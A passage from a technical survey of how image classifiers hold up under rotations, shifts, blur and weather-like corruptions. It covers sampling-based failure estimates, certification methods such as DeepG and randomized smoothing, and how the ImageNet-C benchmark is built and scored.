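| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 82.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 78.9% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
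| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 72.9% | 10.2% | 2.1% |

Shifman and Weiss describe the loss of accuracy as about 1%. That is roughly right for DINOv2, but the two ConvNeXt networks lost about five points. The selected window covers only 39% of the picture, so it can cut off useful parts of the object or its surroundings. If the window leaves out a pedestrian, the classifier will probably make the same error at most small offsets.

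A larger window would preserve more accuracy but give less protection. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the method selects a 224-pixel window from a 256-pixel image, as in ordinary ImageNet testing. By their formula, the bound for one-pixel shifts would be only 78%.

If windows may wrap around the edges, every cyclically shifted copy of an image contains exactly the same set of windows. The method is then perfectly consistent for whole-pixel shifts, and DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.9% without retraining. This is not evidence about aliasing, because the network inside is as sensitive as before and the method only keeps the shift from reaching it.

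### Rotations and corruptions

Anti-aliasing helps somewhat with rotations, as expected if aliasing contributes to those failures. Zhang tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The strongest blur reduced the share of consecutive frames that the network labeled differently from 6.8% to 5.7% for rotations and from 4.9% to 3.8% for shifts.

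The average error on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C fell from 60.6% to 58.1%. Some of this gain reflects the network's better accuracy on clean photographs. The extra error that corruption causes fell from 36.7 to 35.2 points, so aliasing in the layers Zhang repaired can explain only a small part of that extra error.

The gains also vary by type of corruption. Errors fell by 4.4 points for both Gaussian noise and pixelation, which add fine detail that a blur can suppress, and by 3.5 points for JPEG compression. They also fell by 2.8 points for fog, which mostly affects coarse contrast, so removing fine detail can't be the whole explanation. The error for motion blur rose from 61.4% to 61.6%.

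Vasconcelos and colleagues combined their filters with stronger data augmentation and reported improvements for all 15 corruptions. Their network beat a method designed for corrupted images on nine of the 15 and was more accurate on clean photographs (78.8% against 76.1%). According to *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023), a pooling method that keeps the coarse components of a wavelet transform also improved robustness to common corruptions.

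### Use in current models

It is unclear whether any widely used vision model of 2026 includes one of these designs. Training time is a plausible obstacle for alias-free networks, since a sevenfold increase would be very expensive for a model that learns from billions of images. If developers haven't adopted blur pooling or crop selection, training time can't be the reason. Blur pooling's largest filter added about 12% to the running time of Zhang's CIFAR-10 network, and developers can add crop selection to a finished model.

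## Estimating a failure probability by random sampling

Even the repaired networks have guarantees only for cyclic shifts, so a tester interested in real camera images still has to measure how often the networks fail. A grid search shows whether any tested version of a picture fails, while random sampling estimates how often a version fails when its rotation, shift or blur is drawn from a stated distribution D.

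The two results can be far apart. Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 63.4% on random versions and 31.4% over the whole grid. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) expresses the difference in terms of the probability that a picture keeps its label under random noise. Worst-case studies test only whether this probability is below 1, while average-case studies estimate it. However, the probability can equal 1 even when a failure exists, because a single angle in a continuous range has probability zero.

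If a classifier labels some versions of a picture correctly, a single error proves that its results are not uniform across all versions. A random sample without errors, however large, can't rule out errors elsewhere and only limits how large the failing share is likely to be.

### How many draws a claim needs

If a share p of the versions fails, k independent draws find at least one failure with probability

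1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of versions that fail | Found in 10 draws | Found in 100 draws | Found in 1,000 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

The last column also gives a confidence bound. Suppose a tester draws 29,956 versions and none fails. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, this would happen at most 5% of the time, so she can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, if none of n draws fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

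Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% roughly triples the number of draws, to about 92,100, while making the bound ten times lower always takes ten times as many. If exactly one draw fails, the tester needs about 47,400 draws to support the original claim. She has to fix the number in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if she keeps drawing until the result looks good enough.

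When some draws fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that is valid for any failure rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate lies within ε of the true one, where

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. That is adequate for a failure rate of 20%, but the method is very wasteful for tiny rates. A margin of 1 in 10,000 would take about 184 million draws, compared with 30,000 for the clean-run bound.

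### Sampling versions and sampling pictures

These bounds apply only to whatever the tester sampled at random. If she draws 30,000 versions of one photograph, she learns only about that photograph. Drawing one version of each of 30,000 photographs lets her bound the average failure rate over photographs and versions together, but she can't tell which photographs are fragile.

A compromise of 100 versions each of 300 photographs also makes 30,000 runs, but these runs are not independent. Suppose 1% of all photographs fail in every version. A random set of 300 photographs would contain none of them about 5% of the time, so even 30,000 runs without a failure can't support a claim that the failure rate for photographs in general is much below 1 in 100.

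The photographs must also come from the population the claim is about. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that average and worst-case measures of robustness both depend on which images the test set contains. The closer those images are to the boundary between two labels, the less robust the classifier looks. So if a classifier has no failures on a sample of ImageNet photographs, that result doesn't bound its failure probability on images from a dashboard camera.

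### Random rotations, shifts and blur

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, applied sampling bounds to the kinds of change that a camera produces. For each picture, their tool tests whether at most 5% of random versions fail. It keeps drawing until the estimate is clearly on one side of the limit or it runs out of draws. Because the number of draws isn't fixed in advance, the tool needs a wider margin than Hoeffding's, one that holds whenever it stops:

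ε(n) = √((0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n)

The table gives results for an ordinary ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The middle column of results shows the share of pictures that passed the 5% test, with δ set to 1 in 10,000.

| Change | Range | One random version | At most 5% of versions fail | Every grid version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 35° | 76.8% | 32.0% | 26.9% |
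| Translation | up to 30% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaling | up to 30% | 86.9% | 67.1% | 45.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | up to 30% | 92.7% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Gaussian blur | radius up to 3 pixels | 18.1% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

For translations, allowing 5% of versions to fail raises the result by 17 points over the grid figure, so many of the pictures that fail somewhere must fail in only a small part of the range. For rotations the gain is 5 points, which suggests that most pictures that fail at any angle fail at many. The blur figures are hard to interpret because that much blur could make a picture 32 pixels wide unrecognisable to people too.

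The tool's test is strict, because it can count a failure even when the top label stays the same. It takes half the top label's lead over the runner-up and counts a version as a failure if any label's probability changes by at least that much. Suppose "golf ball" has a probability of 60% and the runner-up 20%, so half the lead is 20 points. If a rotation lowers "golf ball" to 35% and spreads the rest over many labels, the answer is still "golf ball", but the tool counts a failure. The true shares of pictures that keep their label are therefore probably higher than the tool reports. But like any measure of consistency, the test by itself would pass a picture that the network always gives the same wrong label.

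On 500 ImageNet photographs, the ranking of networks depended on the kind of change. A vision transformer passed for 41% of photographs under rotation and 30% under blur, while a ResNet passed for 54% and 17%. For rotation, the ResNet needed an average of 5,820 draws and 16 seconds per photograph, largely because the method uses a flexible stopping time and a general-purpose bound. At the confidence level used here, with δ at 1 in 10 billion, the formula requires about 6,900 draws even for a photograph with no failures. If the number of draws were fixed in advance, 449 draws without a failure would support the same claim.

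Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, had used the same half-lead criterion with a different bound. Let Z be the largest change in any label's probability and d half the lead. For any positive number t,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ average of e^(tZ) / e^(td)

The method uses the size of every change, so versions that come close to failing also affect the bound. The true average is unknown, so the method estimates it from 200 random versions, repeats this 30 times, and divides the largest of the 30 bounds by 0.9 as a safety margin. The experiments included rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 20% of the image width for CIFAR-10.

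The method's weak point is its assumption about how much e^(tZ) varies. If the standard deviation is about equal to the mean, the chance that the method reports too low a bound is under 1 in 100 trillion. If the standard deviation is ten times the mean, the guarantee only limits that chance to 55%. A spread that large occurs when about 1 in 100 versions of a picture accounts for nearly all of the mean, so the guarantee is weakest for pictures with rare, severe failures.

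### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) therefore adapts multilevel splitting, which expresses one very small probability as a product of larger ones. The technique dates back to 1951 work on particle transmission.

The method needs a score s that shows how close a version is to failing. Webb and colleagues take the highest score of any other label and subtract the score of the original label. The result is negative while the label holds and reaches 0 when it changes. For a uniform distribution D, the algorithm works like this:

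1. Draw N random versions and calculate s for each.
2. Find the level of s that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N versions again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, undoing any step that takes it below the level or outside the allowed range.
5. Return to step 2 with the new versions, and stop when the level reaches 0.

The failure probability is the product of the shares that survive each round:

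P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × ...

For example, if 10% survive each of five rounds and 30% of the copies then reach 0, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or 3 in a million. Plain sampling would need about a million draws to find three such failures. If no version can fail, the levels move towards 0 without reaching it. The program therefore stops when the running product falls below a chosen threshold, and reports a failure probability of zero. One experiment used a threshold of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

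Webb and colleagues first checked the method on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Formal verification can settle whether any allowed input violates each of the network's 500 properties, and 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and reported a violation probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

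They then added random pixel noise to pictures. On CIFAR-100, with a network of about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while plain sampling took about an hour for 5 million draws. The two methods agreed where failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

Webb and colleagues also applied the method to a digit classifier that they trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training also lowered its failure probability for larger changes of up to 0.2. For changes of up to 0.3, robustness began to decline again after about 20 passes through the training data.

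A reported probability of zero doesn't prove that the network never fails. The random steps may not spread the copies over the whole region above a level, and CIFAR-10 needed more steps than the simpler digits. The method finds failures by following near-failures, so it can also miss a small failing patch if the network is confidently right all around it. This could happen with rotations, where the loss has many separate peaks, but Webb and colleagues didn't test rotations. Starting from 10,000 versions makes a miss less likely than in a gradient search from a single point. Failures can be rare even with only an angle and two shifts, because a patch that covers 1% of the range of each makes up one millionth of all versions.

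### Between the average and the worst case

A single scale can run from the average to the worst case. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, raise the network's loss on each version to the power q, average the results over D and take the q-th root:

(average over t of loss^q)^(1/q)

When q = 1, the measure is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more and the measure approaches the worst-case loss. Suppose nine out of ten versions have a loss of 0.1 and the tenth has a loss of 5. The measure is then 0.59 for q = 1, 3.97 for q = 10 and 4.89 for q = 100. If only one version in 1,000 has a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, the measure is 0.10, 2.51 and 4.67 for the same values of q.

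Plain sampling underestimates the measure for large q because it seldom finds the high-loss versions that contribute most to it. Rice and colleagues start with ordinary random versions, gradually favour those with higher losses, and take the geometric mean of all the losses along the way. They tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using mirror flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and crops of up to 4 pixels.

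| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | Largest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.44 | 2.45 | 4.64 | 5.63 |
| On random versions | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 2.02 |

Training on random versions more than halved the loss across the whole scale, including the worst case. For q = 100, plain sampling would have given a loss of 3.69 for the ordinary network instead of 4.64.

The value of q has no everyday meaning, so nobody can say whether a car needs q = 10 or q = 100. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* and propose a tolerance ρ instead. A picture passes if the classifier fails on at most a share ρ of its random versions, and the quantile accuracy is the share of pictures that pass. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier must be right on at least 99% of a picture's versions.

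They also train networks for this goal. For each training picture, the program draws several random versions and minimises the average loss over the worst share ρ of them, such as the worst two of 20 when ρ = 0.1. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for random pixel noise of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. Adversarial training uses the most damaging pixel changes a gradient search can find.

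| Training | Unmodified | Right on at least 99% of random versions | Right under gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Tolerance-based | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The tolerance-based network is the best of the three against random noise and the worst against an attacker.

### Does adversarial training also reduce random failures?

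*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets and found instead that adversarial training generally protected better against random noise than methods designed for that purpose. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 98.0% of pictures passed the test with a 1% tolerance after adversarial training, and 94.9% after training on random noise.

But these percentages include only pictures that the network classified correctly before the noise was added. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that keeping a wrong answer is not robustness, and they criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including pictures that were wrong from the start. But excluding those pictures hides the lower accuracy of the adversarially trained network, which was right on 83.8% of unmodified pictures, compared with 94.2% for the noise-trained one. Multiplying accuracy by robustness gives 82% of all pictures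 for adversarial training and 89% for noise training, which reverses the ranking. With noise four times as strong, adversarial training scores higher on both measures.

The noise-trained network classified 0.05% of pictures correctly under a gradient attack, compared with 49% for the adversarially trained one. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), which proposes another method for reducing random failures, also describes the worst-case robustness of noise-trained networks as near zero.

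As in Engstrom and colleagues' grid searches, the benefit of adversarial training doesn't seem to extend to rotations and shifts. In tests by Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, adversarial training reduced the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that passed the 5% test from 32.0% to 15.4% for rotations and from 79.4% to 61.7% for shifts. Lower accuracy on unmodified pictures may explain part of these drops. For blur, the share rose from 3.4% to 18.8%.

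### The dispute over the two measures

The main objection to a failure probability is that someone has to choose the distribution D. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that, at the same nominal strength, an ordinary network kept the correct label for 47% of noisy pictures when the noise was uniform, but for only 31% when it was Gaussian and 30% when it was Laplace. A tester could therefore choose whichever distribution gives the best result.

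Defenders of random sampling can reply that a worst-case figure also depends on the tester's choice of range. If the tester can bound the error in D, she can also bound its effect on the estimate. Suppose she samples uniformly and finds a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If no version is more than ten times as likely in real use as under her uniform distribution, the real rate is below 1 in 1,000.

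Critics also object that an average hides rare but severe failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a classifier that labels 30 camera images a second would produce a wrong label about every six minutes if failures were independent. The rate also counts every wrong label equally, however serious its consequences. Webb and colleagues partly address this by noting that D can give extra weight to more damaging failures, though the result is then no longer a plain frequency.

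Critics object that worst-case measures ignore how unlikely an input is. Rice and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the worst case includes noise that wipes out the picture completely. Webb and colleagues argue that a car's vision network will almost certainly never be perfectly robust. If every candidate network fails somewhere, knowing this doesn't help a manufacturer decide which one is safe enough. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend add that safety standards already accept some remaining risk.

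Robey and colleagues support the same side with a theorem about a simple problem, separating two bell-shaped clusters of points in d dimensions with a linear classifier. A classifier that must resist every perturbation up to a given length loses accuracy, however large d is. If it may fail on a fixed share of perturbations, however small, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

A critic could object that robustness to random pixel noise is easy to achieve partly because random noise is a weak test. In many dimensions, a random perturbation hardly moves a picture in the direction that would change its label. For a typical ImageNet input, which has 150,528 pixel values, the movement in any given direction is only about 1/388 of the perturbation's length.

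That argument is much weaker for rotations and shifts, which involve only three quantities. Random draws cover that range fairly well, and the gap between the two measures is smaller. Engstrom and colleagues' network scored half as high over the grid as on random versions, while Robey and colleagues' network fell from 88.6% to 0.7%. For a tilted or shaking camera, a tester can feasibly report both figures.

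Webb and colleagues accept that the worst case is the right measure where someone may choose inputs to cause an error. On a bumpy road, nobody chooses the camera's angle, so the failure probability is more useful, provided that the distribution D comes from measurements of how the camera moves. For fog or glare, D would have to reflect how often each occurs on the road and at what strength.

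## Proving that a prediction holds over a continuous range

A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same for every angle or shift in a continuous range. It therefore covers the versions of a picture that a grid search or a random sample leaves untested.

One way to get a certificate is to bound the pixel values that a rotation can produce, then calculate which outputs the network could give for any values within those bounds. Another is to replace the classifier with a vote over its predictions on randomly altered versions of the picture, then prove a limit on how much the vote can change.

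### Bounding every pixel

To rotate a picture, software finds the point in the original that corresponds to each new pixel and takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it (bilinear interpolation). As the angle grows, that point moves along an arc through the original, so the new pixel's value follows a bumpy curve. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a system called DeepG that encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line:

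1. Rotate the picture to a number of sample angles, and choose the line that stays at or below the pixel's value at all of them with the smallest average gap.
2. Calculate the fastest rate L at which the gap between curve and line can change (a Lipschitz constant).
3. Lower the line far enough that the curve can't drop below it between the samples.

For an interval of angles of width w, the third step uses the inequality

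gap at any angle ≥ gap at the midpoint − L × w/2

Suppose a range of 1 degree is divided into ten equal intervals. The gap can change by at most 0.2 per degree, and the smallest gap at any midpoint is 0.005. No angle is more than 0.05 degrees from a midpoint, so the gap is at least 0.005 − 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.005 everywhere. Lowering the line by 0.005 therefore makes it valid over the whole range.

DeepG needs this rate only for the pixels, not for the network's output. The rate can be calculated from the geometry of the rotation and the values of neighbouring pixels.

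### From pixel bounds to a label

The method then carries the lines through the network layer by layer. Lines work better than simple ranges because they keep track of how pixels change together. Suppose one pixel rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the angle increases, while another falls steadily from 1 to 0. A unit that adds them always gets 1. The lines show this, but the ranges show only that the sum is between 0 and 2.

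A ReLU bends a line wherever its input changes sign, so the method has to enclose the result between new straight lines. This adds some slack, which builds up from layer to layer. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score after the last layer, the network classifies the image correctly at every angle in the range.

If the scores overlap, the network may fail at some angle, or the bounds may be too loose. Cohen and colleagues showed how much the bounds matter by dividing rotations of up to 30 degrees either way into pieces and certifying each piece separately. They certified 86 of 100 MNIST digits with 6-degree pieces and 98 with 1-degree pieces, using the same network and the same digits.

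The share of images certified also depends on how a method bounds the rotation. DeepG treats the rotation and interpolation as a single function, while a faster tool called FGV bounds each arithmetic operation separately. In tests by Cohen and colleagues on one CIFAR-10 network, their version of DeepG certified 65% of pictures, while FGV certified at most 23%, however finely they divided the range. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), which extends such proofs to networks that control a machine from images, also warns that bounds can be loose when a method passes ranges through the transformation. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens the bounds by using several line segments for each curve. With 6-degree pieces, this certified 91 of the MNIST digits instead of 86.

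### Results for small networks

Super-DeepG, a system by Cohen and colleagues, replaces DeepG's slow searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It took at most 8 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, while DeepG took 40 minutes on ordinary processors. The table shows results for the first 100 test pictures of each collection. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

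| Pictures | Layers with weights | Range | Right on unmodified pictures | Certified right over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% |
| MNIST | 4 | shift up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% |
| TinyImageNet | 7 | rotation up to 5° | 59% | 18% |

Every MNIST digit that the network classifies correctly before rotation is proven to stay correctly classified at every angle up to 30 degrees. The same is true of 88% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images over a smaller range of angles, but of only 31% on TinyImageNet. All of these networks are much smaller than ResNet-50, which has 50 layers.

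Training a network specifically for certification can reduce its accuracy on unmodified pictures. One such network for TinyImageNet classified only 26% of them correctly, and Cohen and colleagues certified 13% for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

### Certificates for a moving camera

A camera that turns or moves sideways also changes the perspective. For a flat object such as a road sign, a formula called a homography gives the new position of every point. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to extend the pixel bounds to camera motion. They tested 100 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with turns of up to 5 degrees in one direction. For sideways turns, they certified 25% of the MNIST digits and 7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

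They certified no pictures for the traffic-sign networks under any of six kinds of camera motion, and 178 of the 600 attempts ran out of time. They also tested a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, and certified 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

A missing certificate is weaker evidence of a fragile network than a wrong label is, although Durand and colleagues interpret such results as evidence of fragility. The bounds let each pixel vary between its own lines, so they include pictures that no camera motion could produce, and a network might miss a certificate only because it fails on those. Durand and colleagues also bounded each range in one piece. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for rotations of up to 1 degree to 25% for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10. Some of that drop may come from looser bounds, as it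 did with Cohen and colleagues' 6-degree pieces.

### Smoothing over random rotations

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that rotates the input image by many random angles, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. This avoids calculating bounds through the network. Engstrom and colleagues' voting method is similar, but Fischer and colleagues draw the angles from a normal distribution, which makes a proof possible.

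Rotating the picture before the vote only moves the centre of this distribution. If the move is small compared with the distribution's standard deviation σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the shares of the vote can't change much. Suppose the leading label has a share of at least p_A and the runner-up a share of at most p_B. The winner then stays the same for every rotation up to

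r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ at 30 degrees and shares of 80% and 20%, r is about 25 degrees. The formula uses nothing about the network except how it votes, so it works for networks of any size.

### Interpolation error

The proof assumes that rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 is the same as rotating it once by 30. This is true of points on a plane but not of digital pictures, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again and changes them slightly.

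Fischer and colleagues bound the total pixel difference between rotating an image twice and rotating it once. They then make the network's answer on each rotated copy resistant to any pixel change within that bound, by taking another vote over versions of the copy with random pixel noise. In one ImageNet experiment, they used 50 rotations and 2,500 noisy versions of each, so each picture required 125,000 network runs and took about 100 seconds.

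They certified 16% of ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 30 degrees, using up to 200 rotations per picture. But calculating a strict bound on the interpolation error took too long for images of this size, so they estimated it from ten random angles. They state that the ImageNet certificates therefore hold only against randomly chosen rotations, not against every rotation in the range.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, solve this problem by voting only over pixel noise when they certify rotations:

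1. Rotate the picture to a series of evenly spaced angles.
2. At each angle, take a vote over noisy copies and calculate a radius R within which no pixel change can alter the winning label.
3. Prove that the picture at every angle in between lies within the smallest R of one of the pictures from step 1.

The last step compares pictures without running the network, so it can use a much finer grid. In one CIFAR-10 setting, Li and colleagues ran the network at 556 angles and compared pictures at about 110,000. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much the comparison can change between those angles, much as in DeepG.

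Some changes need no such correction. Two whole-pixel shifts in a row equal a single shift, if mirrored content fills the edges. Gaussian blurs also combine exactly because their squared radii add up, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5. For these changes, Li and colleagues vote directly over the classifier's predictions on randomly shifted or blurred copies of the image.

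### What "with high probability" means

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares, so both methods estimate them from a sample and use a cautious lower limit for the leading label's share. The sample can still be misleading. Li and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of this, and Fischer and colleagues allow 1%.

The 0.1% level is the chance that the certificate is wrong, not the share of angles at which the classifier fails. If the certificate is right, the classifier fails at no angle in the range. Among 500 pictures tested at this level, fewer than one on average would receive a false certificate.

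The guarantee is also stated for exact vote shares. A running system estimates those shares from a finite number of random copies, so it has to abstain when the vote is too close.

These percentages don't account for the risk of programming errors. Fischer et al. corrected their published results after finding a bug in their code, and Li et al. thank a colleague for spotting one in theirs.

### Certificates on ImageNet

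Li and colleagues fine-tuned full-size ImageNet networks on noisy or transformed pictures and tested them on 500 photographs. The last column shows how an ordinary network did when they searched for damaging changes within the same range. That network classified 74.4% of the unmodified photographs correctly.

| Change | Range | Smoothed network, unmodified | Smoothed network, certified | Ordinary network, under attack |
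|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | up to 40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur | radius up to 6 pixels | 59.2% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | up to 30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | up to 30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, the smoothed networks were clearly better. For rotation, the smoothed network was right on 37.8% of photographs under attack, about the same as the ordinary one, and it lost 28 points of accuracy on unmodified photographs. The pixel noise causes much of this loss. Halving the noise raised accuracy on unmodified photographs to 55.6% but cut the certified share to 9.8%, because the protected radius around each sampled angle shrank.

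The rotation certificate also depends on image preparation. Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which is about a fifth of a square image. This suits a camera that rolls around its line of sight, because no new scenery enters the circle. But the proof covers only interpolated copies of one recorded image, and a camera that rolled would record a new image with its own noise.

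### Fog, rain and web-scale models

None of these certificates covers fog or rain. The proofs need a formula that turns a few numbers into every possible version of the picture. Such a formula is hard to write for real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones, and for rain, which puts drops and streaks in unpredictable places. A uniform grey haze would be easy to describe, because each pixel's colour moves in a straight line towards grey as the haze thickens. Even with a formula for fog, the proof would apply only to pictures that the formula can produce.

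According to *GSmooth* (2022), which aims to extend smoothing to more complex changes, earlier smoothing methods could handle only simple changes with convenient mathematical properties. Li and colleagues did test a smoothed network on ImageNet photographs with artificial fog, snow, frost and other corruptions at the highest severity. It classified 21.9% of them correctly, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network, but these are test results without a guarantee.

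None of the certificates applies to a web-scale model either. Smoothing could work in principle, since it requires only the model's predictions. But Li and colleagues' method already took about 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and the model would have to stay accurate on noisy or transformed copies of each photograph.

### From one picture to the next

The certificates are the strongest evidence that uniform regions exist around individual pictures. For 65 of Cohen and colleagues' 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, the same correct answer holds for infinitely many rotated versions. The true number of uniform regions may be higher, because loose bounds miss some of them and the count excludes pictures that the network gets wrong at every angle.

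A tester can't tell from a correct answer alone which pictures the method can certify. The classifier was also right on nine unmodified pictures that the method couldn't certify. Each certificate applies to only one classifier. If a manufacturer certifies a smoothed network and then, to save time, installs the original without the vote, the proof doesn't apply to the installed network.

A proof for one pedestrian also does not carry over to another. For new pictures, the certified share is only a statistical estimate. If Cohen and colleagues' 100 pictures were a random sample, the share among all such pictures would be between about 55% and 74%.

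A system could instead certify each picture as it arrives, but by then the camera may already have tilted. Proving that the label is stable around the tilted picture doesn't show that the upright one would have had the same label, because rotating the picture back doesn't undo the interpolation and restore the original. Fischer and colleagues handle this by bounding the interpolation error for originals the system never sees. In a test on 100 rotated MNIST digits, they certified 91 as having both the correct label and the same label as the upright digit. The method took about 20 seconds per digit, which is far too slow for a moving car.

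## Benchmarks of synthetic noise, blur, weather and compression

Researchers have no proof that covers fog, snow or sensor noise, so they test networks on examples. They use software to corrupt a fixed set of photographs, then count how many a network misclassifies. Results for different networks are comparable if everyone uses the same corrupted photographs.

### How ImageNet-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the best-known set, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, which networks don't see in training:

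- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The strength ranges, in their words, "from negligible to pulverizing".

Shot noise arises because light reaches a camera sensor as separate photons. A pixel that receives 50 photons on average may get 43 in one exposure and 58 in the next. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. To simulate shot noise, a program can treat a pixel's brightness v, on a scale from 0 to 1, as an expected count of λv photons. It draws a count n from the Poisson distribution with that mean and sets the new brightness to n/λ.

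Lowering λ makes the noise stronger. If white corresponds to 100 photons, a mid-grey pixel receives 50 on average, and the count typically varies by about 7, or 7% of the full brightness range. If white corresponds to 4 photons, the same pixel receives 2 on average, and the count typically varies by about 1.4, or 35% of the range.

For fog, Hendrycks and Dietterich use the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw clouds:

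1. Give the four corners of a square random values.
2. Set the centre to the average of the corners plus a random amount.
3. Set the middle of each side to the average of its neighbours plus a random amount.
4. Repeat with the smaller squares this creates, using smaller random amounts each time.

The algorithm's early rounds produce broad banks of fog, and later rounds add wisps. It generates a new fog pattern for each photograph but uses no information about the scene, so a distant hill can come out clearer than a pedestrian standing in front of it.

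Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the 15 corruptions. They supply four others, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for testing methods during development.

### One score from 75 error rates

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the network's error rate for corruption c at level s, and A(s, c) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

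CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c)

where the sums run over the five levels. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. A lower score is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

An accurate network can get a good mCE simply because it started with few errors. The relative version therefore subtracts the error on clean photographs at every level:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E(clean)) / Σₛ (A(s, c) − A(clean))

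Suppose a network has an error of 24% on clean photographs and 32%, 38%, 48%, 56% and 71% at the five levels of fog, for a fog total of 245. AlexNet has a clean error of 43.5% and an average error of 81.9% under fog, for a total of 409.5 over the five levels.

CE(fog) = 245 / 409.5 = 59.8%  
relative CE(fog) = (245 − 5 × 24) / (409.5 − 5 × 43.5) = 125 / 192 = 65.1%

The invented network makes about 60% as many errors as AlexNet in fog, and fog adds about 65% as many errors to its total as to AlexNet's.

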